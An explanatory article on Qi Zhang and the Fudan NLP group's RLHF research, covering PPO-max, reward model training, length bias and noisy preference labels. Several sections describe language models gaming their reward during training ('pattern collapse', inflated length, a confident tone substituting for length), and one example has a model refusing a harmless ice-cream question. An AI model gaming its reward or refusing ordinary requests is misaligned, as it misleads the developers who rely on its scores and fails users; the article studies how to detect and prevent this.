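# Qi Zhang, Fudan NLP and the robustness of reward models

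## Qi Zhang, the Fudan group and how RLHF works

Qi Zhang (张奇) is a professor of computer science at Fudan University in Shanghai. He works on natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language. Since 2023, much of his published work has been on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce answers that people prefer. According to an undated profile on the Association for Computational Linguistics wiki, he received his first degree from Shandong University in 2003, spent a year as a research intern at Bosch in Palo Alto, completed his doctorate at Fudan in 2009 and began working in its School of Computer Science that April. The bibliography dblp uses numbers to distinguish dozens of researchers called Qi Zhang, including a chemist at Fudan.

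Zhang is a professor in the Fudan NLP Lab, which Wu Lide founded more than forty years ago and Xuanjing Huang now heads. Huang and Xipeng Qiu are also professors there, and Tao Gui is a pre-tenured associate professor. Gui, Zhang and Huang are often senior authors together on papers, with students leading the work and listed first. The two reports at the centre of the group's RLHF research follow this pattern. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) and *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) both list Zhang as a corresponding author. Rui Zheng, the first author of Part I and second author of Part II, was a doctoral student when Part I came out.

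Zhang has described the division of labour in much the same way. In *研发AI大模型，助力视障者“看见”世界* ("Developing a large AI model to help visually impaired people 'see' the world"), Chen (2024) reported for the university newspaper on MouSi, the lab's model for interpreting images, and a phone app built around it that describes streets, museums and mislaid objects aloud to blind users. Zhang told the newspaper that the project's real leaders were students just starting out, who kept finding approaches nobody else had tried. He also said that technology should change more people's lives, and that he hoped MouSi would help blind people leave the house and try more kinds of work. A search found no talk, interview or article of his on AI risk or governance, so the views on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) described below come from papers he co-wrote.

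### Robustness before ChatGPT

The group worked on robustness before it turned to RLHF. A system can score well on a test set but fail when the wording changes in a way that should not matter, and several of the group's papers from 2021 and 2022 are about measuring or reducing that weakness. TextFlint is a toolkit that rewrites test sentences, for instance by swapping names or adding typing errors, and measures how far a model's accuracy falls. Flooding-X stops fine-tuning from driving the training error to zero, because a model that fits its examples perfectly has often memorised their quirks. *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models* searches a large network for a small subnetwork that stays accurate when an attacker edits the text to fool it.

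The underlying problem is that a model trained on labelled text will use whatever predicts the labels. If most of the bad film reviews in its training data contain the word "not", it can do well by looking for "not", and its test score won't show this as long as the test reviews come from the same source.

RLHF makes the problem worse. The reward model, which scores answers in place of a human judge, is trained on labelled text too, so it can also come to depend on a cue such as the length of an answer. A film-review classifier encounters text that exposes its weaknesses only by accident, but RLHF trains a second model to raise the reward model's score, which rewards the second model for finding such weaknesses.

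### One prompt, two answers

After pre-training, a language model continues text in the style of what it has read, good and bad. Zheng and colleagues say this results in invented facts, bias, and toxic and sometimes harmful content. The usual aim is to make the model helpful, honest and harmless, and RLHF works toward this in three stages.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues written by people. The resulting SFT model can hold a conversation, but it draws its words at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can get quite different answers. A request for a famous singer's home address, for instance, appears with two answers in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human judgements from the AI company Anthropic. Wang and colleagues reproduce both. One refuses because giving out the address would be illegal and unethical.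 The other gives a street address in Los Angeles and warns that it may be out of date.

In the second stage, a human labeler compares the two answers and picks the refusal. The refusal becomes the "chosen" answer and the address the "rejected" one, and together they form a preference pair. Developers train the reward model on many thousands of such pairs. The model usually starts as a copy of the SFT model, but they replace its last layer, which produces probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), with one that produces a single score for the whole answer. A higher score should mean a better answer.

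Labelers say which answer is better and never by how much, so there is no correct score to copy. The Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical method for ranking competitors from the results of their matches, gets round this by turning two scores into a probability:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training then minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the pairs:

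loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If a half-trained reward model gives the refusal 1.0 and the address 0.2, the gap is 0.8, σ(0.8) is about 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would drop to 0.31 and the loss would rise to 1.17. Training therefore raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected one's, with the strongest push where the model has the order wrong. Once the gap is wide, the pair has almost no further effect on the model. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the Anthropic data, and the average gap for the address prompt was 9.16, which gives a loss of about 0.0001. Another prompt asks for help with an outdoor running routine, and both answers merely ask the user what kind of running or program they want. The average gap for that prompt was 0.0027, which gives a 50.07% chance that the chosen answer is the better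 one.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding 100 to both scores would not change it, so a reward of 3 is meaningful only when compared with the reward for another answer to the same prompt.

Zheng and colleagues add a second term to the loss that also trains the reward model to write the chosen answer itself. In the formulas printed in Part I, the first version of the loss is missing its minus sign, and the extra term has a plus sign where its stated purpose, imitation, needs a minus.

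### Training against the score

The third stage further trains the SFT model, now called the policy, with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that limits how much each update can change the model. The policy receives a prompt and writes an answer one token at a time. Each token counts as an action, which the policy chooses based on the dialogue so far. The reward model then scores the finished answer. If the policy sometimes refuses to give the singer's address and sometimes gives it, the refusals score higher, and PPO makes the tokens that led to them more likely next time.

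No human takes part in this loop. The policy's improvement is measured only by the reward model's scores, which is why Zheng and colleagues hold that the reward model's quality sets the upper bound on how good the policy can get.

The score is not the whole reward, however. PPO maximises

total reward = r − η·KL

where r is the reward model's score and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the SFT model. More exactly, it is the average, over the answers the policy now writes, of the logarithm of the policy's probability for an answer divided by the SFT model's. The coefficient η sets the price of moving. Suppose the SFT model refused to give the address one time in twenty and the policy now refuses every time. Treating all refusals as one answer, the ratio is 20 and its logarithm about 3.0. With η at 0.1 the penalty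 is 0.3, so a refusal that scored 2.0 counts as 1.7.

Refusing was the desired response in this case, but it was still penalized because the KL penalty ignores whether a change is an improvement. Zheng and colleagues give two reasons for using the penalty. Subtracting the KL term acts partly as a bonus for variety, which keeps the policy from settling too early on a single way of answering. It also keeps the policy's answers similar to those the reward model saw in training, where its scores are most reliable.

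Running all this means holding four models in memory at once:

- the policy, which writes the answers;
- the critic, which estimates at each token how much reward is still to come (Zheng and colleagues call it the value model);
- the reward model, which scores the finished answer;
- the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model that supplies the other half of the KL comparison.

PPO uses a critic because a single score for a whole answer, which may be two hundred tokens long, does not show which tokens helped. PPO compares the outcome with the critic's prediction to give each token its own share of credit or blame. Training updates the policy and the critic, while the reward model and the reference model stay fixed.

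Zheng and colleagues worked with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, four 7-billion-parameter models take up about 56 gigabytes of memory, before counting the working data that training stores. Later methods reduce this by loading fewer models. In his 2025 lecture slides, *大语言模型对齐技术* ("Alignment techniques for large language models"), Huang sorts alignment methods by how many models they load, with four for RLHF, three for group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and two for direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, so it needs neither a reward model nor a critic. GRPO drops only the critic, and compares each answer's score with the average for a batch of answers to the same prompt.

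### The MOSS-RLHF release

On 20 February 2023 Xipeng Qiu's team at Fudan put MOSS online, a ChatGPT-like chatbot named after the computer in the film *The Wandering Earth 2*. The public response surprised them. In an interview in Fudan University's *复旦团队发布MOSS模型，研究成果将开源* (2023) ("Fudan team releases MOSS model, research results to be open-sourced"), Qiu said the team built MOSS because ChatGPT was not available in mainland China and foreign developers were unlikely to put the Chinese language first. OpenAI had not published how it built ChatGPT, so the team had to work out how to build MOSS from scraps of public information.

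RLHF was one of the steps still missing. OpenAI's 2022 report on InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor, named PPO as the algorithm but left out the training details, and most of what people knew about PPO came from games and control problems. Finding workable settings for a large language model by trial and error takes a lot of computing time. Zheng and colleagues say this kept many researchers from attempting RLHF at all.

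In response, they released MOSS-RLHF in 2023, which included the code for PPO-max, their more stable version of PPO, and two reward models, one for Chinese and one for English. The reward models may have been more useful than the code to a small laboratory, which could use them instead of paying people to label thousands of preference pairs. Part I lists Qiu, MOSS's main developer Tianxiang Sun, and researchers from ByteDance among its co-authors. But Alibaba Cloud's repost of the launch announcement, *FudanNLP团队最新成果,借助RLHF实现人类对齐的MOSS-RLHF来了* ("The Fudan NLP team's latest result: MOSS-RLHF, aligned with humans through RLHF, is here"), credits Gui and Zhang's research group. The plan was to apply PPO-max to MOSS itself.

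The announcement is promotional and its examples are selected, but one of them shows well what the group wanted. The model is asked whether a man was right to eat a takeaway meal after seeing that nobody had collected it downstairs. Before RLHF, it answers that this was morally acceptable and even showed his honesty and sense of justice, then warns of prosecution under a rule about the misuse of information networks. After RLHF, it says he was wrong because the food belonged to someone else, and suggests contacting the courier or the restaurant.

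Part I overstates the "absence of open-source implementations", since Microsoft had released RLHF training code, DeepSpeed-Chat, in April 2023. But few accounts explained which settings keep the training from collapsing, and few reward models could judge answers in Chinese. A workshop paper from the same project, *Delve into PPO*, won a best paper award at the NeurIPS machine learning conference that December.

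The second release came with Part II in 2024 and consisted mostly of data. Wang and colleagues published their code for training reward models and a new version of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Each preference pair in it includes the average score gap from their ten reward models and a measure of how much the ten differed. Someone training a new reward model can use these figures to find pairs in which neither response is clearly better, like the running-routine pair, and decide how to handle them. The release also included a validation set that the group cleaned with help from OpenAI's GPT-4.

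Zhang, Gui, Zheng and Huang wrote a textbook in Chinese for readers who needed more background, *Large Language Models: From Theory to Practice* (大规模语言模型：从理论到实践). It covers pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and how to build and evaluate applications.

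## Stopping a model from exploiting its reward during training

When Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model with ordinary PPO, the training loss settled and the reward kept rising, which would usually suggest that training was going well. But human judges and GPT-4 did not find a matching improvement in the answers. The policy had fallen into a few fixed patterns that the reward model scored too highly. Part I calls this form of reward hacking "pattern collapse".

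Neither the reward nor the training loss could have revealed the problem, because the policy had learned to inflate the reward, and a settled loss shows only that training is running smoothly. The Fudan team compared good and bad runs and recommends watching the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model, its answer length and its perplexity. Perplexity measures how unsure a model is of each next token. A model that gives every token it writes a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. In the collapsed runs, the policy moved far from the SFT model, its answers became uniformly longer, and its perplexity fell. Low perplexity is often a good sign, but in a chatbot that handles varied questions it can mean that the model is repeating a template.

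These measurements need no human judge, so developers can follow them throughout training. The researchers could use them to spot a run that was going badly wrong, but the measurements do not measure quality, and it was hard to tell two models of similar ability apart. The researchers also plotted the reward scores on held-out prompts. The distribution kept its shape while training was stable and grew a long tail of very high scores after the collapse, so they argue that the best version of a model comes from before the collapse.

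### How PPO limits each update

PPO already has a brake of its own. The policy writes a batch of answers, and PPO then updates it on that batch. For each token, PPO divides the probability the policy now gives it by the probability it had when the policy wrote it. With ρ for this ratio, PPO maximises the average of

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where A, the advantage, is how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted, and the clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

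Suppose a token had a probability of 0.20 and now has 0.30, so ρ is 1.5. With an advantage of 2 and ε at 0.2, the first term is 1.5 × 2 = 3.0 and the second is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. PPO takes the smaller, 2.4, which stays the same if the probability rises further, so the token gets no more push from this batch. If the advantage were −2, the terms would be −3.0 and −2.4. PPO would take −3.0, which does change with the probability, so the clip would not stop it from pushing the token's probability back down.

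The advantage is itself an estimate. Let V be the critic's prediction at each token, r the reward received there and γ a discount on later rewards. The critic's error at token t is δₜ = rₜ + γV(next token) − V(this token), and PPO adds up the errors from that token onward:

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

When λ is 0, the estimate depends heavily on the critic's accuracy, while at 1 it relies on the rewards received, which vary a lot from one answer to the next. Zheng and colleagues set λ to 0.9.

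However, the clip compares the policy only with its own recent version, not with the SFT model, so thousands of small, permitted steps can still end in a collapse. In the group's tests, changing the clipping range made little difference and did not stabilise training.

### The parts of PPO-max

The group tried many known modifications to PPO on language models and combined the ones that helped into PPO-max.

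The first change is to the reward. PPO-max subtracts the running average from each score, divides by the standard deviation, and cuts off anything beyond a limit δ:

adjusted reward = clip((r − mean) / standard deviation, −δ, δ)

If scores average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a score of 4.0 is six standard deviations above average. With the limit δ set at 0.8, it counts as 0.8, the same as a score of 1.4. The policy therefore gains nothing extra from extremely high scores, which are often the reward model's mistakes. A tighter limit of 0.3 kept training stable for a while, but KL divergence and the other warning measures kept rising, which the researchers took as a sign that training would collapse later. They recommend a looser limit combined with other constraints.

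The most important of those is the KL penalty, which PPO-max applies token by token. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, the reward model's score arrives at the end of the answer, while each token carries its own deduction:

deduction = η × (log of the policy's probability − log of the SFT model's)

If the SFT model gives a token a probability of 0.20 and the policy gives it 0.30, the difference in log probability is about 0.41, and with η at 0.05 the deduction is 0.02. This is tiny for one token, but it adds up over an answer that departs from the SFT model throughout. Of the policy constraints the group compared, only this penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards variety in the policy's choices, kept training stable for long. With the entropy bonus, changing one threshold by 10% was enough to make the run fail.

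The Fudan group found the KL penalty critical, but Anthropic's researchers had come to nearly the opposite view. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), they set the coefficient at 0.001 and wrote that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". Their KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty typically reduced the reward by less than 0.1. The Fudan group used a coefficient fifty times as large.

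The two coefficients are hard to compare directly because the Fudan group normalised its rewards while Anthropic used raw scores. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that dividing every reward by ten has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying the coefficient by ten. Model size may also matter. Anthropic's reward models went up to 52 billion parameters, and its researchers found that larger reward models were harder to exploit and smaller models were harder to keep stable, so a 7-billion-parameter policy trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model probably needs the penalty more.

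*SuperHF* (2023), which proposes a supervised alternative to PPO, offers some outside support for the Fudan view. It tests ten KL coefficients in ordinary RLHF. The average reward was −2.86 with no penalty, rose to −1.85 at a coefficient of 0.2 and fell to −2.13 at 0.4. The supervised method also went wrong without a penalty. When asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, the model replied that the conversation violated community standards. However, Part II later found that PPO can stay stable without a penalty.

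The remaining parts of PPO-max have less evidence behind them:

- **Critic pre-training.** PPO-max starts the critic as a copy of the reward model, which has learned to score whole answers and has never had to make a prediction at each token. Training the critic alone first gave better advantage estimates and a steadier start. Starting from the SFT model instead led to much the same result in the end.
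- **A small experience buffer.** The buffer holds answers waiting for use in updates. If it is large, the policy learns from answers that a much older version of itself wrote. In an extreme test of this, the group saw only some late fluctuations, milder than it had expected.
- **Pretraining loss.** PPO-max also trains the policy to predict ordinary text from pre-training, so that it does not lose general knowledge while learning to please the reward model.

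PPO-max also clips the critic's loss and the overall size of each update. With all these measures, training stayed stable for 10,000 steps.

### How the trained models compared

The group then asked people to compare answers from the RLHF models with answers from the SFT models they started from. On harmful English prompts, people preferred the RLHF model 62% of the time and the SFT model 5%, and the rest were ties. In one published example, a user asks for a scam to use on old people. The SFT model explains how to set up a fake charity, and the RLHF model refuses. On ordinary requests for help, the RLHF model's lead was much smaller, 44% to 30%. GPT-4's ratings were similar, with more ties on the harmful English prompts.

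In a second test, GPT-4 compared the models' responses with those of the June 2023 version of ChatGPT. After RLHF, the English model lost 24% of comparisons, down from 45%, and the Chinese model lost 29%, down from 37%. The test used only harmful prompts, so it provides little evidence of how helpful the models were. Part I describes the results in its introduction as "comparable alignment performance with ChatGPT", but says in its evaluation section that the models still lag behind.

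These comparisons show what RLHF adds to an SFT model, but not what PPO-max adds to PPO, because the judges did not compare any model trained with ordinary PPO. The evidence for PPO-max over PPO comes from training curves, and the authors say they aimed for stability more than final performance.

Despite these gains, the Chinese model scored lower after PPO on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese covering 52 subjects. Adding pretraining text to the training recovered part of the drop. Part I is inconsistent about whether PPO-max includes this text. It lists the pretraining loss as a component of PPO-max, but its C-Eval chart shows PPO-max and the version with pretraining text as separate models.

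### Separating length from quality

Answers got longer early in training whichever constraint the group used. Zheng and colleagues suspected that the reward model was the cause, and their error analysis supported this suspicion. In one example, the reward model scored two answers to the question of who the gymnast Zou Kai is. It gave a much higher score to the longer answer, which contained a made-up date and place of birth, than to the shorter one, which had both right.

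Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), including Zhang, studied this problem in *Loose lips sink ships*. They scored 4,000 answers from an SFT model and found that longer answers tended to get higher scores. Some of this may be deserved, since fuller answers are often more useful. But if annotators favour long answers, or good answers in the training data merely happen to be longer, a reward model can learn to use length as a shortcut, which PPO will then exploit.

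To reduce length bias, Shen and colleagues train two reward models, or "experts", together. They want to keep the main expert, which has 7 billion parameters, and use the other, which has 560 million, to absorb the bias. They make the second expert small and give it a higher learning rate because small models trained this way tend to learn crude patterns first. They also add random noise to its input, which blurs the meaning of the words but doesn't change how many there are, so length is one of the few things the small expert can still use.

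The method, called product of experts, multiplies the two models' probabilities, which amounts to adding their scores. Training adjusts both models so that the combined score ranks the chosen answer above the rejected one. Suppose the small expert scores the longer answer in a pair 2 points higher. If people chose the longer answer, the combined model already gives that choice a probability of about 88% before the main expert contributes anything, so the main expert learns little from the pair. If people chose the shorter answer, the probability is only 12%, and training pushes the main expert strongly towards rewarding whatever made the shorter answer better. After training, the group discards the small expert, and PPO uses the main one alone.

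With Alpaca, a version of the LLaMA model trained to follow instructions, the new reward model prevented a little under 60% of the growth in answer length that ordinary PPO caused. Answers to HH-RLHF prompts averaged 513 before reinforcement learning, 689 after ordinary PPO and 586 with the new reward model. The results table gives no unit, but the group capped answers at 512 tokens, so these are probably characters.

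The evidence on quality is weaker. Human judges gave the new model a win rate of 57% against ordinary PPO, counting ties as half a win, and GPT-4 gave it about 60%. Its win rate against the SFT model was only 54% with human judges. Ordinary PPO may therefore have made the SFT model slightly worse, though the human comparison used only a limited number of examples. The reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs rose by about half a percentage point at most.

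Shen and colleagues also write that their method achieves higher reward scores, but the results in their table are mixed. On HH-RLHF, the LLaMA reward model gave the BLOOMZ-based policy trained with their method 1.87, against 1.08 for its PPO counterpart, while the LLaMA-based policy dropped from 1.58 to 1.47 and Alpaca's score stayed about level. A lower score from a reward model that favors long answers doesn't necessarily mean the answers are worse, so these scores are weak evidence for or against the method.

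The link with length also remained. The rank correlation between score and length, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for BLOOMZ, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for LLaMA and from 0.18 to 0.14 for Alpaca. The authors acknowledge that they reduced the bias without eliminating it.

The same paper reports a small experiment on length bias in summarising Reddit posts. PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.05 produced summaries with an average length of 51, compared with 220 without the penalty. GPT-4 preferred the shorter summaries 58% to 42%. The KL penalty can therefore limit the effect of a bias that the reward model still has.

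### Giving hard prompts more weight

PPO maximises the average reward, which a policy can raise by improving on easy prompts while neglecting hard ones. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) changes PPO's objective so that a policy gains less by doing this.

Their method sorts the policy's answers into two groups, and nobody has to label them. It adds a small classifier to the critic, which already predicts reward and so has some basis for telling easy cases from hard ones. Training pushes the classifier to find the split that makes the two groups' average returns differ as much as possible, a return being the total reward for an answer. The policy is then trained to close the gap:

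objective = average return − β × variance of the group returns

If the easy group averages 3 and the hard group averages 1, the variance is 1. If the hard group's average rises to 2, the variance falls to 0.25. Training alternates between the policy, which narrows the gap, and the classifier, which searches for a new split that widens it.

The method also multiplies the KL penalty by the probability that an answer belongs to the easy group. If the normal coefficient is 0.1, an answer with a 90% chance of being easy has a coefficient of 0.09, and one with a 20% chance has 0.02. This gives the policy more room to experiment on prompts where it is doing badly and less room to exploit prompts where it already scores well. A low return may mean that the prompt is hard, but it may also mean that the reward model judges such prompts poorly. In that case, the looser penalty is risky because it gives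 the policy more freedom where the scores are less reliable.

The group tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Human judges preferred it to PPO with a KL penalty on all three tasks, with many ties:

| Task | Against PPO with KL penalty (win / tie / loss, %) | Against DPO (win / tie / loss, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 38.7 / 35.5 / 25.8 | 30.5 / 43.0 / 26.5 |
| Helpful prompts | 28.5 / 60.7 / 10.8 | 30.3 / 55.5 / 13.2 |
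| Summaries | 37.1 / 42.7 / 20.2 | 32.1 / 45.6 / 22.3 |

On harmful prompts, GPT-4 rated the method about equal to DPO, which is much simpler, with 29.6% wins and 29.5% losses. This weakens the case for adding a classifier and another setting to an algorithm that people already found hard to tune.

Most of the benefit came from the grouping. With only the adaptive KL penalty, the method won 31.1% of comparisons against PPO on harmful prompts and lost 30.1%. With only the grouping, it won 35.2% and lost 28.5%. The results also depended on the weight β. They were best at 0.01, and at 1 the method lost to PPO on both harmful prompts and summaries.

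Because the aim was better performance on unfamiliar data, the group also tested the models on prompts from other sources. The method won more often on these than on familiar data, except for slight drops against the SFT model and DPO on summaries. Its losses to PPO without a KL penalty on summaries fell from 32.2% to 12.8%. The paper's significance test is less convincing because it checks whether wins, ties and losses depart from equal thirds. Two equally good models that tied nearly every time would also produce a significant result, so the reported p-value of 0.017 against PPO with a KL penalty is weak evidence that the method is better.

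### PPO and length bias in 2025 and 2026

PPO is still widely used in RLHF, though it has more competition. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, still call it the industry standard. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, find that RLHF remains dominant for alignment, while reinforcement learning for reasoning increasingly uses rewards that a program can check. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe PPO as the dominant method of the early large systems and an important baseline since. They also list its weaknesses, which Part I covered: it depends on the quality of the reward model, the KL penalty takes tuning, and training is expensive.

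Miao and colleagues argue that the token-level KL penalty, which the Fudan group found so important, restricts the policy too much because it penalises every change in wording, even changes unrelated to reward hacking. They found that hacked answers are outliers in the internal representation of a specially trained reward model, so they instead penalise distance from normal answers in that representation.

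GRPO has no critic, so PPO-max's critic pre-training is unnecessary. It calculates an answer's advantage by taking the answer's reward, subtracting the average reward for all the answers to that prompt, and dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards. If four answers score 1, 1, 3 and 3, their advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1, and every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. But GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio and usually a KL penalty, so much of what the group studied in 2023 still applies.

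It also does nothing in itself about length bias. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, report that models trained with GRPO still write needlessly long answers, and that in RLHF the cause is a reward model that favours length. The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty for length, but then the policy can gain by writing very short answers, however bad. Li and colleagues multiply the reward instead:

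new reward = reward × 1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

When α is 1, an answer of average length keeps half its reward, and one twice as long keeps a third. Shortening a worthless answer adds almost nothing to its reward, because there is little reward to begin with. In the experiments, models trained this way performed as well as those trained with ordinary GRPO and gave much shorter answers.

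Miao and colleagues credit Shen and colleagues with first revealing length bias in RLHF, and many other fixes have followed. Lamparth and colleagues question whether such fixes remove bias or just replace one bias with another. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using GRPO with a length penalty. The answers got shorter as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither problem appeared without the penalty. Length and a confident tone both tend to raise the reward, so when longer answers no longer did, training pushed the model towards a more confident tone instead.

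They then proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can show whether a fix has removed a bias or moved it elsewhere. None of the 30 published fixes they surveyed came with enough evidence to tell. They recommend training a policy against the corrected reward and measuring what else changes. In 2023, Shen and colleagues used PPO to train policies against a corrected reward and measured length, perplexity and human preference, but they did not check whether the shorter answers had become more confident or more flattering.

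## Training and testing reward models

The group claimed in Part I of its reports that the reward model's quality "directly determines the upper bound of the policy model". In Part II, published six months later, the group set out to build "a more robust reward model".

The usual test of a reward model is accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. Zheng and colleagues trained their reward models for 1,000 steps, about one pass through the data, and accuracy had almost levelled off by step 200. But when they used the 200-step version for PPO, the results were unsatisfactory. They give no figures for this, but conclude that accuracy alone is not enough to judge a reward model. One likely reason is that accuracy measures only which answer scores higher, while PPO also learns from the size of the difference. A reward model that scores the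 better answer 0.01 higher is as accurate as one that scores it 2 higher.

### Finding doubtful labels

People often disagree about which answer is better. Wang and colleagues cite agreement rates of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and the crowd workers who labeled HH-RLHF, and about 73% among OpenAI's labelers. So some of the labels a reward model learns from are probably wrong.

To find them, the group averaged each pair's score gap across its ten reward models, which were all trained on the same pairs in different random orders. Wang and colleagues call this average the preference strength. It was below zero for about 25% of the training pairs, so the models on average scored the rejected answer higher, even though they had been trained to do the opposite. In one such pair, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen answer is "That's a tough one", and the rejected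 one is a paragraph of sensible advice. The pair's preference strength is −5.86, which under the Bradley–Terry formula gives the chosen answer a 0.3% chance of being better.

GPT-4 then labelled the validation pairs again. It agreed with the original labels for only 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest preference strength, 54.4% of pairs with a strength near zero (little better than chance), and 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength.

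The group also trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the data. On the validation set, the models trained on the two weakest tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. The other six models were all useful, though the one trained on the strongest tenth was not the best.

### Flipping, smoothing and margins

The simplest remedy is label flipping, which swaps the chosen and rejected answers in the weakest pairs. When the group flipped the labels in the two weakest tenths and trained on them again, accuracy improved, so these pairs contain useful information.

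Label smoothing is more cautious, and treats each label as only probably right. If p is the probability the reward model gives to the chosen answer, the loss becomes

loss = −(1 − α)·log p − α·log(1 − p)

With α at 0.1, the loss is lowest when p is 0.9, which corresponds to a score gap of about 2.2. Widening the gap further raises the loss, so training doesn't push the model to become more certain than that. This also helped with the strongest pairs, on which ordinary training quickly drove the loss to almost zero as the model learned superficial patterns.

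The third technique, the adaptive margin, asks for a wider gap where the preference is stronger. In its standard form, with μ for the preference strength, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − μ)

If the chosen answer leads by 1 point, the loss is 0.31 without a margin. With a margin of 2 it is 1.31, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Part II prints μ outside σ, where it would add the same amount to the loss whatever the scores were, and so would not affect training. Since Wang and colleagues report that the margin improved accuracy, the formula is probably a misprint.

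These experiments do not rule out the risk that flipping labels could reinforce the reward models' mistakes. The ten models learned from the same data, so they can make the same mistakes. In Part I, a user asks for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi pastry. People preferred an answer that asked for more information, but the reward model gave a higher score to one that confidently called kleicha a porridge. If all ten models made this mistake, the pair would have a negative preference strength, and flipping its label would teach the next model the same mistake. GPT-4's labels offer some protection, but GPT-4 has its own biases.

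*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that disagreement between annotators may be more than noise, because people can reasonably judge the same answer in different ways. Its reward model produces a distribution of possible scores for each answer, which tends to have several peaks where annotators disagree more.

The group tested its reward models by using them to train 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policies with PPO and no KL penalty. The policy's KL divergence rose sharply and fluctuated late in training with the ordinary reward model and with the one that had only a margin, but it rose steadily with the three that flipped or smoothed doubtful labels. Part I had found the KL penalty critical, so the penalty may have worked partly by protecting the policy from a reward model trained on bad labels. But these runs lasted only 2,000 iterations, so they don't show that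 longer training can work without the penalty.

In evaluations by GPT-4, the new reward models clearly improved answers to harmful prompts, but improved answers to ordinary requests for help less. Wang and colleagues suggest that labels for harmful prompts may have been especially noisy, or that learning to be harmless may conflict with learning to be helpful. In one example, a homeless user wants to live in a Walmart. The SFT model gives tips on blending in with the customers, and the policy trained with the ordinary reward model refuses to answer. The policy trained with smoothing and a margin advises against it and suggests local organisations that could help with shelter.

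Part II also tried contrastive learning, which trains the reward model to give similar internal representations to two slightly altered copies of the same input and different ones to different inputs. This made rewards steadier during PPO and slightly improved the resulting answers.

### Adapting the reward model to a changing policy

Distribution shift remains a problem even when the labels are clean. The preference pairs contain answers from the SFT model, and as PPO changes the policy, the policy's answers become less like those in the pairs. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) name poor performance on unfamiliar data as one of the main reasons reward models are not robust in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*. Wang and colleagues found that as the policy changed, the reward model gave increasingly similar scores to the policy's different answers to the same prompt, which leaves PPO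 with little to learn from.

The obvious solution is to have people label the policy's new answers, but this is expensive. MetaRM, the method proposed in Part II, uses the new answers without labelling them. Each training step has four parts:

1. Take several of the current policy's answers to each prompt and measure how far apart the reward model's scores are. For each two answers, the measure is σ of the absolute difference between their scores. It is 0.52 for a difference of 0.1 and 0.88 for a difference of 2.
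2. Change the reward model's parameters slightly, in the direction that spreads these scores out.
3. With the changed parameters, calculate the ordinary loss on the original preference pairs.
4. Work out which change would reduce that loss, and apply it to the parameters from before step 2.

MetaRM therefore learns more from some old preference pairs than from others. Suppose the policy now refuses every harmful request, and its refusals differ only in whether they suggest a safer alternative. An old pair in which people preferred the refusal with a suggestion would help distinguish the new refusals, so MetaRM learns more from it. A pair that compares a refusal with a dangerous answer may help less.

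However, the measure in step 1 rewards any difference between scores, whether or not the better answer scores higher. Only the old labels indicate which answer should score higher.

The group alternated between updating the reward model and training the policy with PPO. After each round, GPT-4 compared the policy's answers with the SFT model's. The table gives the policy's win rate, with ties counted separately:

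| Round | Harmful prompts (%) | Helpful prompts (%) | Summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 39 | 51 |
| 2 | 65 | 62 | 55 |
| 3 | 69 | 73 | 67 |
| 4 | 64 | 67 | 78 |
| 5 | not reported | not reported | 72 |

The dialogue tests used 100 prompts of each kind, so the drop from 69% to 64% on harmful prompts could easily be chance. But the win rate fell in the last round on all three tasks, and human judges' ratings followed the same pattern. In round four of the dialogue training, the reward kept rising as the win rate fell. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward may no longer be reliable and that the method has an upper limit. MetaRM can get more out of old labels, but probably only for a few rounds.

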